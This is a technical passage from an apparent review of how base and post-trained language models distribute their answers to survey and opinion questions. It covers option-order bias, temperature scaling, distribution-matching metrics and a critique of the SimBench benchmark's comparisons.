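The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the options are reordered. Positional skew is how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across the letters. On two-option questions, a model that flips on 20 per cent of them and always picks A when it flips gets the same overall score as one that flips on all of them and picks A only 60 per cent of the time. The first model's answers are mostly stable, but we can learn almost nothing about the second model's preferences from its answers.

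Answers flipped most often when the two leading options had similar probabilities. If this carries over to opinions, letter habits will distort answers most on questions where a model's probabilities are most evenly split, and so will affect base models more than assistants with narrow answers. Ok and colleagues also found that combining each option order with its reverse made answers more stable, partly by producing the same wrong option more consistently.

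In some recent assistants, order matters much less. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It asked each screening question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. Listing an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points, and all 33 answers were the same in 82.7 per cent of question-model pairs. A preference for A could not produce that result, because reversing the options would change the answer. Answers to follow-up questions were less reliable, and in a yes/no format GPT-5 mini shifted by 23.3 points towards the option listed last.

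Other models still have strong answering habits. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved Phi-3-mini-Instruct's average survey responses by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls this a base model, although it is instruction-tuned. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still strongly favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Shuffling the options can't correct that because the preference is for the word, so the researcher has to reverse the question.

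### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison between a base model and its assistant should present every option beside every letter equally often. For models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) calls reordering the only viable remedy, since telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias. Four rotations are enough for four options, but they break up an ordered scale. Reversing the scale keeps it readable but doesn't balance the letters. A model that always chooses A would then split its answers between the two extremes and look polarised. Researchers should also report the entropy within each order, because averaging answers across orders hides it.

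Researchers should also report how much probability falls outside the answer options for both models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that base models gave far more invalid responses than instruction-tuned ones, and often listed several options instead of choosing one. Assistants can also fail to answer with a letter. In the census study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to be told to reply with a single letter, because otherwise their five most probable tokens included no answer letter on most questions. Tjuatja and colleagues kept sampling until they got a valid answer, and dropped GPT-4 because valid answers were so hard to get. If only a twentieth of a model's probability is on the letters, the rescaled distribution describes only the one in twenty responses in which the model picks a letter.

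A base model can score well just by spreading its answers, even if it spreads them more than people do, so both models should also be compared with a uniform distribution. On the Pew questions, Llama-2-7B scored 0.135 better than its chat version but only 0.005 better than a uniform distribution.

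## Whether adjusting the temperature makes the two models comparable

If post-training mainly made a model's answers too narrow, a researcher could widen them and compare the two models on equal terms. Raising the temperature widens every answer distribution at once, and Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected some post-trained models' confidence on questions with right answers by setting the temperature to 2.5. On opinion questions, this works only if post-training changed the answer distributions in the same way that lowering the temperature would.

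### Sharpening and shifting

For any two answers A and B, a temperature T changes the log-odds as follows:

log[*p*ᴛ(A)/*p*ᴛ(B)] = (1/T) × log[*p*(A)/*p*(B)].

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between every pair of answers by T. Because T is positive, the log-odds keep their sign, so changing the temperature never changes which of two answers is more likely.

Suppose a base model splits 60 to 40 between "favour" and "oppose" on some policy, and its post-trained version splits 99 to 1. The log-odds of "favour" (in natural logarithms) have risen from 0.41 to 4.60. A temperature of about 0.09 would produce this change by multiplying the base model's log-odds by 11.3. Adding 4.19 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 66, would also produce it. With only one question, we can't tell which happened.

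A second question, on which the base model splits 40 to 60, distinguishes the two explanations. Multiplying the base model's log-odds by 11.3 gives a split of 1 to 99, while adding 4.19 gives about 98 to 2. The table shows the predictions for other base-model splits.

| Base model's probability of "favour" | After multiplying log-odds by 11.3 | After adding 4.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01% | 94.3% |
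| 40% | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

Sharpening makes the most likely answer even more likely, so it has no effect on a model that is evenly split between answers, but a shift moves that model almost all the way to "favour".

Raising the temperature undoes only the sharpening. At T = 11.3, the sharpened model returns to the base model's splits of 60/40 on the first question and 40/60 on the second. The shifted model also returns to 60/40 on the first question, but its split on the second is 58/42. Its entropy is 0.97 bits on the first question and 0.98 on the second, almost the same as the base model's, even though it favors the opposite answer on the second question.

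### A test over many questions

With enough questions, a researcher could estimate how much of each change took place. The questions need a common direction, so that a positive log-odds always means, say, the more liberal answer, whether that answer is "favour" (on immigration) or "oppose" (on the death penalty). If *xᵢ* is the base model's log-odds on question *i* and *yᵢ* is the post-trained model's, the researcher fits the line

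*yᵢ* = *a* + *b xᵢ* + *eᵢ*.

The slope *b* measures sharpening, the intercept *a* measures a shift towards the liberal side, and *eᵢ* is the part of the result on question *i* that the line doesn't explain. If training only sharpened the answers, *a* is zero and *b* is above 1, whereas if it only shifted every question by the same amount, *b* is 1 and *a* is not zero. None of the studies described below reports a result from this proposed analysis.

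The slope and the intercept each have a possible cause at the reward-training optimum. A reward for typical text raises the slope, and an equal reward gap on every question moves the intercept. On questions with more than two answers, the researcher can fit the line to one pair of answers per question, such as the most liberal and the most conservative, and then check the other pairs, because a temperature would multiply all of their log-odds by the same factor.

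A preference for the letter A or a tendency to agree will show up in the intercept as a political shift unless the liberal answer comes first on half the questions and means agreeing on half.

Noise in the base model's answers is harder to handle. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found that base models' answers were close to uniform after averaging over option orders, so the values of *x* may cluster around zero, where small errors matter most. Suppose the true relation is *y* = 10*x*, but half the variance in the measured *x* comes from wording and answer letters. The fitted slope will be about 5. If the base model also leans liberal by 0.4 on average, the average *y* is 4. Because the fitted line passes through both averages, its intercept is 4 − 5 × 0.4 = 2, which would look like a shift even if training had only sharpened the model's answers. Averaging over several wordings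 and all the option orders reduces this error, and a regression method that allows for errors in *x* can correct some of the rest.

Comparing log-odds also gives too much weight to near-certain answers. Raising an answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to its log-odds, about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, but hardly changes what the model does. A researcher who counts 1,000 sampled answers can't reliably measure the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999.

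Even a well-measured slope doesn't prove that the sharpening had nothing to do with opinions. If annotators favor the same answers as internet text on most questions, rewarding their opinions will widen the leads those answers already have in the base model. A value shift can also differ by topic, and one that is large on abortion and absent on tariffs may show up mostly in the variation the slope doesn't explain. The test is therefore better at ruling out pure sharpening than at confirming it.

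### Temperatures fitted to people's answers

Researchers have often chosen a temperature for a different purpose, to bring one model's answers closer to people's. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked post-trained models to predict how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country answered survey questions. The questions came from American and international surveys and a new survey about how likely people were to read certain books.

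They scored each prediction by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the predicted distribution match the human one. For each dataset and each way of describing the group, they searched for the temperature that brought the model's letter probabilities closest to the human answers. They also asked the models to write out a percentage for each answer. Lower scores are better, and a uniform distribution scored 0.363.

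| Model | Letter probabilities | With a fitted temperature | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.291 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.244 |

Before the adjustment, all three models were worse than a uniform distribution at matching people's answers. Afterwards, both GPT models were better than uniform, so their letter probabilities had contained information about people's answers that was hard to see while the distributions were too narrow. GPT-4's written percentages were better still, which suggests that adjusting the temperature did not recover everything the model could report.

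The Llama result is odd because a very high temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, so an unrestricted temperature search should have given a score no worse than about 0.363. On the international questions, the fitted temperature made Llama's score worse (0.491 against 0.455), although leaving the temperature at 1 would have kept the original score. The search may have covered too small a range, or some answers may have had a recorded probability of zero, which changing the temperature cannot raise. Either way, the result is weak evidence that Llama's narrowing is of a different kind from GPT-4's.

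Meister and colleagues also tested a model on a task that involved no opinions. They told it how likely a biased coin was to land heads, then had it simulate a flip. Its probabilities for H and T were still far from the figures in the prompt. A fitted temperature reduced the error, and the model did much better when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. Adjusting the temperature can therefore correct some narrowing that has nothing to do with values, as we would expect if training had sharpened the answers.

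All of these temperatures were chosen using the human answers they were meant to match. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) shows how much that matters. On about 1,500 Pew questions, the mean Wasserstein distance between a small model's answers and people's was 0.22. Using one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. The paper calls the unadjusted model the "base model", but it is Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which is post-trained, so the figures don't compare a base model with an assistant.

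Fitting a separate temperature to each question comes close to giving the model the human answers. On a two-option question, the fitted temperature can make the model match the human split exactly whenever the model and the public favour the same answer, however narrow the model's distribution was. When they favour different answers, the best temperature is the highest one allowed, because an even split is the closest the model can get.

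The shifted model from the earlier example splits 98 to 2 on a question where people split 40 to 60, so its total variation distance from people is 0.58. At T = 10, Jo's upper limit, the distance is 0.19, and at an infinite temperature it would be 0.10. The score improves because raising the temperature pushes the model's answer toward an even split, not because the model has become better at predicting people's answers.

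Even this generous method left half of the original distance. Some of the rest must come from questions where the model ranks the answers in the wrong order, and some from questions with three or more options, where one temperature can't correct every ratio. Fine-tuning can change the order. After Jo trained the model on other Pew questions, its mean distance on unseen questions was 0.13, clearly lower than with a single temperature, and the method didn't require human answers to those questions.

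A single temperature also applies the same adjustment to questions that divide people and questions on which they agree. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo ten times whether each of 101 texts per dataset was abusive or offensive, using temperatures near 0, at 0.8 and at 2. They then compared its answers with several people's judgements. In a dataset where the annotators were unanimous on 42 per cent of texts, the extra spread in the model's answers at T = 2 reduced their distance from the annotators' judgements to 0.22, from 0.26 near zero. In a dataset where the annotators were unanimous on 86 per cent of texts, it increased the distance from 0.08 to 0.10.

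### Exam questions and wrong answers

A similar comparison is possible with exam questions, which have right answers. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 post-trained models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) with students on multiple-choice questions in reading, American history and economics. They showed each question four times, so that every option appeared once in each position, and fitted a separate temperature for each model, subject and level.

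The larger models were more overconfident and needed higher temperatures. After the adjustment, they came closer to the students' answers than the smaller models did. But only a few very large models clearly beat a simple baseline, and only on one set of English reading questions. The baseline gave the right answer a fixed probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong answers. The models usually identified the right answer but were poor at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. If a model gives a popular wrong answer less probability than an unpopular one, changing the temperature can't reverse their order.

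Säuberli and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tested base models and got very similar results, though the post-trained models tended to do slightly better. This suggests that a fitted temperature can remove most of the difference between the two, at least on exams. The evidence is limited because the footnote gives no figures and the researchers fitted the temperatures to the same answers they used for the evaluation. Exam questions also have a right answer, which makes both models more likely to favour the same option, whereas on an opinion question post-training may have changed which option is most likely.

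### Raising the sampling temperature

The studies so far mostly adjusted probabilities after recording them. A researcher who can only sample answers has to raise the model's temperature, which affects every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model puts 0.969 on one answer letter, 0.01 on each of three others, and spreads the last 0.001 evenly over 50,000 other tokens. At T = 3, only about 1 per cent of samples would be valid answers, because those other tokens would together hold nearly all the probability. Providers may also cap the temperature. The maximum for GPT-3.5-turbo in Pavlovic and Poesio's study was 2, which would flatten a 99-to-1 split only to about 91 to 9.

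*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B from its base version through the three stages of Tulu 3. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey in the role of real respondents from 12 countries. A description of about 60 words gave the model each respondent's age, sex, religion and broad values. For each question and country, the study divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

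| Model | Spread ratio | Exact matches with the real respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about half of the spread, and the later stages barely changed it. These figures all come from greedy decoding (T = 0), where a model always gives its most probable answer. If fine-tuning had only sharpened the base model's distributions, every greedy answer would have stayed the same and the ratio would still be 1.22. The most probable answer must therefore have changed for many personas. Some of that change may come from the prompts, because the base model received plain text to complete and the fine-tuned models received a chat message with instructions.

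Greedy decoding also hides what a temperature acts on. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

Var(answer) = Var(average answer for each persona) + average Var(answer within a persona).

At T = 0 each persona gives one answer, so the simulation has no variation within personas. Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor of each persona's average answer would have a spread ratio of about 0.31. Squaring that gives about 0.1, so roughly nine-tenths of the variance lies within personas. A ratio of 0.59 therefore doesn't show how narrow the model's answer distribution was for any one persona.

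The base model's 1.22 is not a sign of quality either. Its answers varied more than people's but matched them less often than a rule that always gave each question's most common answer, which was right 52.6 per cent of the time. Some of the model's variation was probably noise.

Ziaei then varied the temperature for two models that were further trained in the study with DPO on other World Values Survey questions. This test did not include the base model or its fine-tuned successor.

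| Model after survey training | Spread ratio, T = 0 | Spread ratio, T = 1 | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 7.1% |

The distance from people's answers hardly changed for either model. The study concludes that raising the sampling temperature does not recover the lost spread within the range it tested. That limit is important because the highest temperature tested, T = 1, leaves a model's distribution unchanged rather than flattening it. The test therefore compared the models' leading answers with ordinary samples from distributions that were already narrow.

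The share of answers that changed roughly indicates how narrow the answers were. If 3.7 per cent of Tulu's answers changed, it gave its leading answers an average probability of about 0.96. With the other 0.04 spread evenly over three options, T = 3 would lower 0.96 to about 0.58. Temperatures above 1 would have produced more varied answers, but we don't know whether those answers would have been closer to people's. Qwen's results give some reason for doubt, because its answers became slightly more spread out but no closer to people's. The study did not measure the models' underlying scores, which could have shown whether the less probable answers came in a sensible order.

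A greedy answer can leave out variation that the model is able to describe. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o gave the same answer for every persona, a spread ratio of zero. When Ziaei had the model write out a probability for each answer and sampled from those probabilities, the ratio rose to 1.02. But on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the same method produced far too much variation, with a ratio of 2.02. Accuracy over all six questions fell from 51.2 to 39.5 per cent.

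### Random variation and different people

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* compared raising the temperature with giving the model more information about the respondent. The models received a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire, then filled in another as that person. The researchers calculated the correlation between the real scores on the first questionnaire and the simulated scores on the second across 40 people, and compared it with the correlation in a panel of 2,058 people. The table shows the average error over six pairs of questionnaires.

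| Model | Default temperature | Default + 0.2 | Default + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The error rose with temperature for all three models. The defaults were 0.8 or 1.0, so the highest setting was only 1.4, and six pairs with 40 people each is a small sample. But the consistency across models supports the result, which is also expected because a higher temperature adds random variation unrelated to the person whose answers are in the prompt. That variation tends to weaken the relation between the person's two sets of answers.

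Giving the model information about people restored the spread of its answers much better than adjusting the temperature did. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 put 60 per cent of its answers on the midpoint of a five-option scale and never used the second or fourth option. At the same temperature, giving it real people's answers to a personality questionnaire raised its mean entropy from 1.24 to 2.01 bits, compared with 2.20 for real respondents.

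The mixture account of base models explains the difference. Personas add variation between simulated respondents, while a higher temperature only makes each respondent less certain. Raising the temperature could therefore give the simulated population the right entropy while making each member answer almost at random. This comparison covered one model and one scale, and it does not show whether personas would make a base model and an assistant give similar answers.

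### What happens to the average on an ordered scale

On an ordered scale, widening the distribution of answers can also change the average opinion. Suppose an assistant answers on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favour) with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.70, which give a mean of 4.56. At a temperature of 3, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.11, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.37, and the mean falls to 3.70. The model seems to have moved from strong to mild support, although the adjustment was meant to correct only its confidence.

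*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* explains that raising the temperature flattens the distribution of answers, which pulls its mean towards the centre of the scale, in this case 3. Lowering the temperature also causes error, because it moves the mean towards the most probable answer. In the paper's tests, temperatures below 1 made the predicted national averages less accurate with every prompting method.

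The paper proposes a correction that holds the mean still. With *k* for an answer's place on the scale, the adjusted probability is

*q*(*k*) ∝ *p*(*k*)^(1/T) × exp(γ*k*),

where γ is whatever number returns the mean to its original value. The second factor adds γ to the log-odds of each answer over the one below it. The correction therefore combines the two changes from the start of this section, a scaling and a shift, and unlike a temperature alone it can change which answer leads.

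Raising the temperature while holding the mean fixed works well when the mean is not too near the end of the scale. On a five-point scale, probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05 have a mean of 3.84 and an entropy of 1.06 bits. With T = 3 and the mean held at 3.84, they become about 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.46 and 0.27, and the entropy rises to 1.91 bits.

For the assistant with a mean of 4.56, the correction does almost nothing.

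| Adjustment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 4.56 | 1.27 |
| T = 3 | 0.091 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.247 | 0.374 | 3.70 | 2.14 |
| T = 3, mean held at 4.56 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.210 | 0.693 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

A five-point distribution with a mean of 4.56 can't have an entropy above about 1.27 bits, because so much of its probability must be near the top of the scale. All of the extra spread at T = 3 came from lowering the mean. When an assistant's average is this extreme, researchers can't widen its answers much without also changing its apparent opinion. If the base model's average was 3.7, they also can't tell from that one question whether training sharpened a mild lean or added a strong one.

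*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to all the other questions, which is a stricter test than fitting the temperature to the same question it adjusts. With the mean held fixed, the spread of the simulated answers came much closer to the spread of people's answers. But holding the mean fixed assumes that the model's average was already right, which would be doubtful if post-training had shifted the model's values.

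### Choosing what to fit the temperature to

Fitting the temperature to human answers suits a researcher who wants to know how well each model predicts a population once its confidence is corrected. The base model needs its own fitted temperature too, since adjusting only the assistant would give the assistant an advantage. The researcher should fit both temperatures on questions outside the test and report both models' scores beside that of a uniform distribution. If the best temperature is extremely high, the model's top-ranked answers probably matched the human answers so poorly that a nearly uniform distribution scored best.

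A researcher can instead raise the assistant's temperature until its average entropy matches the base model's, to see whether the two models would favour the same answers if they were equally uncertain. This needs no human data and leaves any change in the leading answers visible. But matching entropy is not evidence that the distributions agree. Pavlovic and Poesio found texts on which the model's entropy equalled the annotators' while its probabilities were far from theirs. The method also uses the base model's spread as the standard, even when much of that spread comes from a preference for particular answer letters.

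Fitting the temperature on separate factual questions tests whether general overconfidence is large enough to explain the narrowing of opinions. The researcher chooses the temperature at which the assistant's probabilities best match how often it is right, then applies the same temperature to the opinion questions. Kadavath and colleagues' T = 2.5 would turn a 99-to-1 split into about 86 to 14. If the base model had split 60 to 40, most of the narrowing would still need another explanation. If the factual temperature consistently restored the base model's split across questions, that would strongly support lost calibration as the explanation.

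The choice of factual questions could affect the answer. Easy ones may not show how the assistant behaves when it is unsure, and Säuberli and colleagues fitted temperatures that varied with the subject and level of the exam as well as with the model. A fairer set would contain factual questions that divide the base model about as much as the opinion questions do. For example, a factual question that it splits 60 to 40 between a right and a wrong answer could be matched with a policy question that it splits 60 to 40 between "favour" and "oppose".

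## Whether distribution-matching scores compare the two models fairly

Fitting a temperature to people's answers requires a score for how closely two distributions match, and so does any claim that base models represent the public better than assistants do. The usual scores measure different things, so two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. The ranking under a single score can also reverse when the mix of questions changes.

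### Location and spread

Let *p* be people's answer distribution on a question and *q* the model's. Total variation distance adds up the differences between them and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(a) − *q*(a)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and it ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey says they are "very enthusiastic" about driverless vehicles and a model gives that answer a probability of 0.70, the distance is 0.30 whether the remaining probability is on "somewhat" or on "not at all".

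Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move along the scale. If *P*ⱼ is the share of people who choose one of the first *j* answers out of *k*, and *Q*ⱼ is the model's probability for the same answers, then

W = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + … + |*P*ₖ₋₁ − *Q*ₖ₋₁|.

In the same example, W is 0.30 steps if the misplaced probability is on "somewhat" and 0.90 steps if it is on "not at all". Dividing by *k* − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses Santurkar and colleagues' Wasserstein-based score because survey answers usually have an order, which KL divergence ignores.

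Both distances respond to location (which answers the model favours) and to spread. The ratio of standard deviations, the model's divided by people's, responds only to spread, and a value below 1 means that the model's answers vary less. The collision ratio also responds only to spread. It compares how often two independent answers to the same question agree:

R = C(*q*)/C(*p*), where C(*p*) = Σ *p*(a)².

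A ratio above 1 means two answers from the model match more often than answers from two people do. At R = 2, the model has half as many effective answers as people do. Unlike the standard deviation, the collision ratio ignores the order of the answer options. An even split between the two ends of a four-point scale has the same collision probability as an even split between the two middle options, but three times the standard deviation.

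The table applies these measures to three invented models on a two-option question. (With two options, Wasserstein distance equals total variation.)

| People's split and measure | Even split | 99 to 1 on the majority answer | 99 to 1 on the minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40, total variation | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 60 to 40, ratio of standard deviations | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 to 40, collision ratio | 0.96 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
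| 95 to 5, total variation | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 95 to 5, ratio of standard deviations | 2.29 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 95 to 5, collision ratio | 0.55 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

By total variation, the evenly split model is much closer to people who divide 60 to 40, and the model that is nearly certain of the majority answer is much closer to people who divide 95 to 5. The two models tie when 74.5 per cent of people choose the majority answer. On a questionnaire that mixes 60-to-40 and 95-to-5 questions, the nearly certain model has the lower average distance once more than 41 per cent of the questions are 95-to-5. A researcher's choice of questions can therefore determine which model scores better, even if the researcher doesn't intend it.

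The two measures of spread give identical results for the last two models, although only one of them favours the same answer as the public. A model that reversed people's 60-to-40 split would still have a perfect collision ratio of 1. Like entropy, these measures show how narrow a model's answers are but not which answer it favours.

Which model scores better also depends on the distance measure. KL divergence from people to the model, Σ *p*(a) log[*p*(a)/*q*(a)], is large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. Averaged over one 60-to-40 question and one 95-to-5 question, it is 0.37 bits for the evenly split model and 0.88 bits for the model that favours the majority, so the evenly split model scores better. The ranking reverses under total variation, which averages 0.275 for the evenly split model and 0.215 for the other.

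*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found a similar disagreement between scores when models predicted experts' answers to security surveys. The match looked close by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL divergence. For most models, it looked much worse by a score based on χ², which divides each squared error by the expected share and so penalizes excess probability on rare answers.

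Some researchers therefore report differences in the mean and in the spread separately. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) reports the difference between the model's mean and people's mean, divided by people's standard deviation, and separately the ratio of the two standard deviations. Its simulated consumers varied less than real people in every configuration.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) calculated the ratio of standard deviations for each question in four datasets and found medians of 0.49, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.99, the last from only four questions. The calculation left out questions on which the model gave every simulated participant the same answer, including 28 in the dataset with a median of 0.49, so the true median there is lower. The paper adds that a model could reproduce a population's answers exactly but assign them to the wrong people, an error that none of these measures would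 detect.

### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It combines 20 datasets into one multiple-choice test and reports results for 45 models. The questions include survey items, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, ratings of jokes and tests of general knowledge. Each prompt describes a group, such as American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the model predicts how that group's answers were distributed.

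The score compares the model's total variation distance from people with that of a uniform distribution U:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(*p*, *q*)/TV(*p*, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform one scores 0. The formula's denominator is zero when people are evenly divided, so Hu and colleagues instead divide by the uniform distribution's average distance over the whole dataset. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. The table shows some of the base models and their post-trained versions.

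| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Olmo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

Post-training raised the scores of the largest models and lowered those of most of the small ones. To find out which questions were responsible, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, grouping the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers. On questions where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied, and above an entropy of about 0.8 post-training lowered the score.

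Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that base models preserve the diversity of human opinion and that post-training removes it. But a base model with no information about opinions could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a dataset has one question that splits people 60 to 40 and another that splits them 95 to 5. A model that always answers 50 to 50 scores 64 on the first and −64 on the second, because the score divides a model's error by the dataset's average baseline error, not by the baseline error for each question. A model that always puts 99 per cent on the majority answer scores −42 and 85. The second model therefore scores much higher where people mostly agree and much lower where they are divided. The two models tie when the majority is 74.5 per cent, which corresponds to a normalised entropy of 0.82, close to SimBench's crossover.

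That closeness may be a coincidence, since many SimBench questions have more than two options and the real models are neither perfectly even nor so certain. Most of the base models also scored above zero, so they had some information about people's answers. But part of the pattern must come from the arithmetic. In a regression over individual questions, the distance between the base models' answers and people's fell by about 0.25 as the normalised entropy of people's answers rose from 0 to 1. On two-option questions, a uniform distribution's distance would fall by 0.5. As in the census study's comparison of groups, a model that is close to uniform is helped to match evenly divided people, whatever they think.

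Some of the consensus questions also have little to do with opinions. One dataset asks whether Emily Dickinson is an example of a famous poet. Better knowledge would improve a model's predictions on questions like this, because most people get them right. SimBench scores correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, although across only eight models.

Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to the different objectives of the two training stages. Base training penalises a model for missing any part of the data's distribution, whereas reward training with a KL penalty is "mode-seeking", so it concentrates on one peak of its target distribution. But if a model can represent the target exactly, matching it is optimal under either objective, and a model can do so on a question with four answers. The narrowness then comes from the target itself, which is sharply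 peaked when the KL penalty is weak or the reward gap is large.

### Two effects, or two ways of asking

Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of post-training from the harm done by lower entropy. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Using two regressions, they estimated that post-training lowered the normalised entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11, and that raising entropy from 0 to 1 added 15.6 points to the score with post-training held constant. Multiplying these figures gives the harm from lower entropy, which is −1.74 points in the paper, allowing for rounding. The remaining effect of post-training was +6.46 points, so the net effect was +4.72.

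The paper attributes the +6.46 to a likely improvement in instruction-following, but the analysis did not measure instruction-following. The figure therefore includes every effect of post-training that doesn't come from a change in entropy. The second regression also uses a single estimate of entropy's benefit for all questions, although the comparison by entropy suggests that a wide prediction helps when people disagree and hurts when they agree. The average of −1.74 therefore depends on SimBench's mix of questions.

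A larger problem is that Hu and colleagues used different methods for the two kinds of model. For base models, they read the probabilities of the answer letters. For post-trained models, they used a verbalised distribution, in which the model writes a percentage for each answer. Every comparison between a base model and its post-trained version therefore involves a difference in both training and method, and the +6.46 includes the effect of both. The fall of 0.11 in entropy also compares letter probabilities with written percentages, so it is not the narrowing that earlier sections describe.

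The results for Olmo 2 show how much this could matter. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 13.8 before post-training, −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.4 after DPO. The method changed at the first step, so the drop there may not all be damage from fine-tuning. The second and third models both wrote percentages, and the score rose by 30 points between them. Perhaps fine-tuning alone had left the model poor at writing percentages in the required format, and DPO improved that. With 32 billion parameters, the score also fell after supervised fine-tuning and rose after DPO, but with 7 billion it fell at both steps.

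In the paper's appendix, written percentages scored much better than letter probabilities for every post-trained model tested both ways, and the letter probabilities often scored far below zero. This agrees with Meister and colleagues' results for GPT-4. The comparison justifies using percentages to measure how well a post-trained model can predict people's answers. It doesn't show how base models would do with the same request, so we can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of post-training.

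The two prompts also set different tasks. Both first tell the model that it is "a group of individuals" with certain characteristics. The letter prompt then asks for one of the options and forbids explanation, while the other prompt asks what percentage of the group would choose each option. If a group that splits 60 to 40 has to give one answer, the majority's is the obvious choice, so a model that puts a probability of 0.99 on that answer may be following the prompt correctly. A low score for the letter probabilities would then show only that the model was not answering as a randomly drawn member of the group.

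*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows that a model can treat such requests as calls for a single answer. On 20 OpinionQA questions with five personas each, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of the 100 combinations. In another test, the researchers gave it a target distribution over two options and then swapped their shares. The model responded to the swap by changing its answer from A to B, but it never produced the 30-to-70 split they had asked for.

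*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the percentages models wrote when asked for a distribution with distributions built from their repeated answers. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote percentages. The main exceptions were models fine-tuned to imitate people in behavioural research, such as Centaur, a Llama model trained on the results of laboratory experiments. Centaur ranked second among the models when the researchers counted its answers and last when they asked it for percentages.

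SimBench lists Centaur as a base model, although its developers had fine-tuned it. Centaur scored 8.5, against 1.2 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version, and did relatively well on questions that divide people. A smaller model trained the same way scored 14.5, far above the 8-billion-parameter base and post-trained models. Further training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. But if Centaur had been prompted for percentages, as the other post-trained models were, it would probably have scored much lower.

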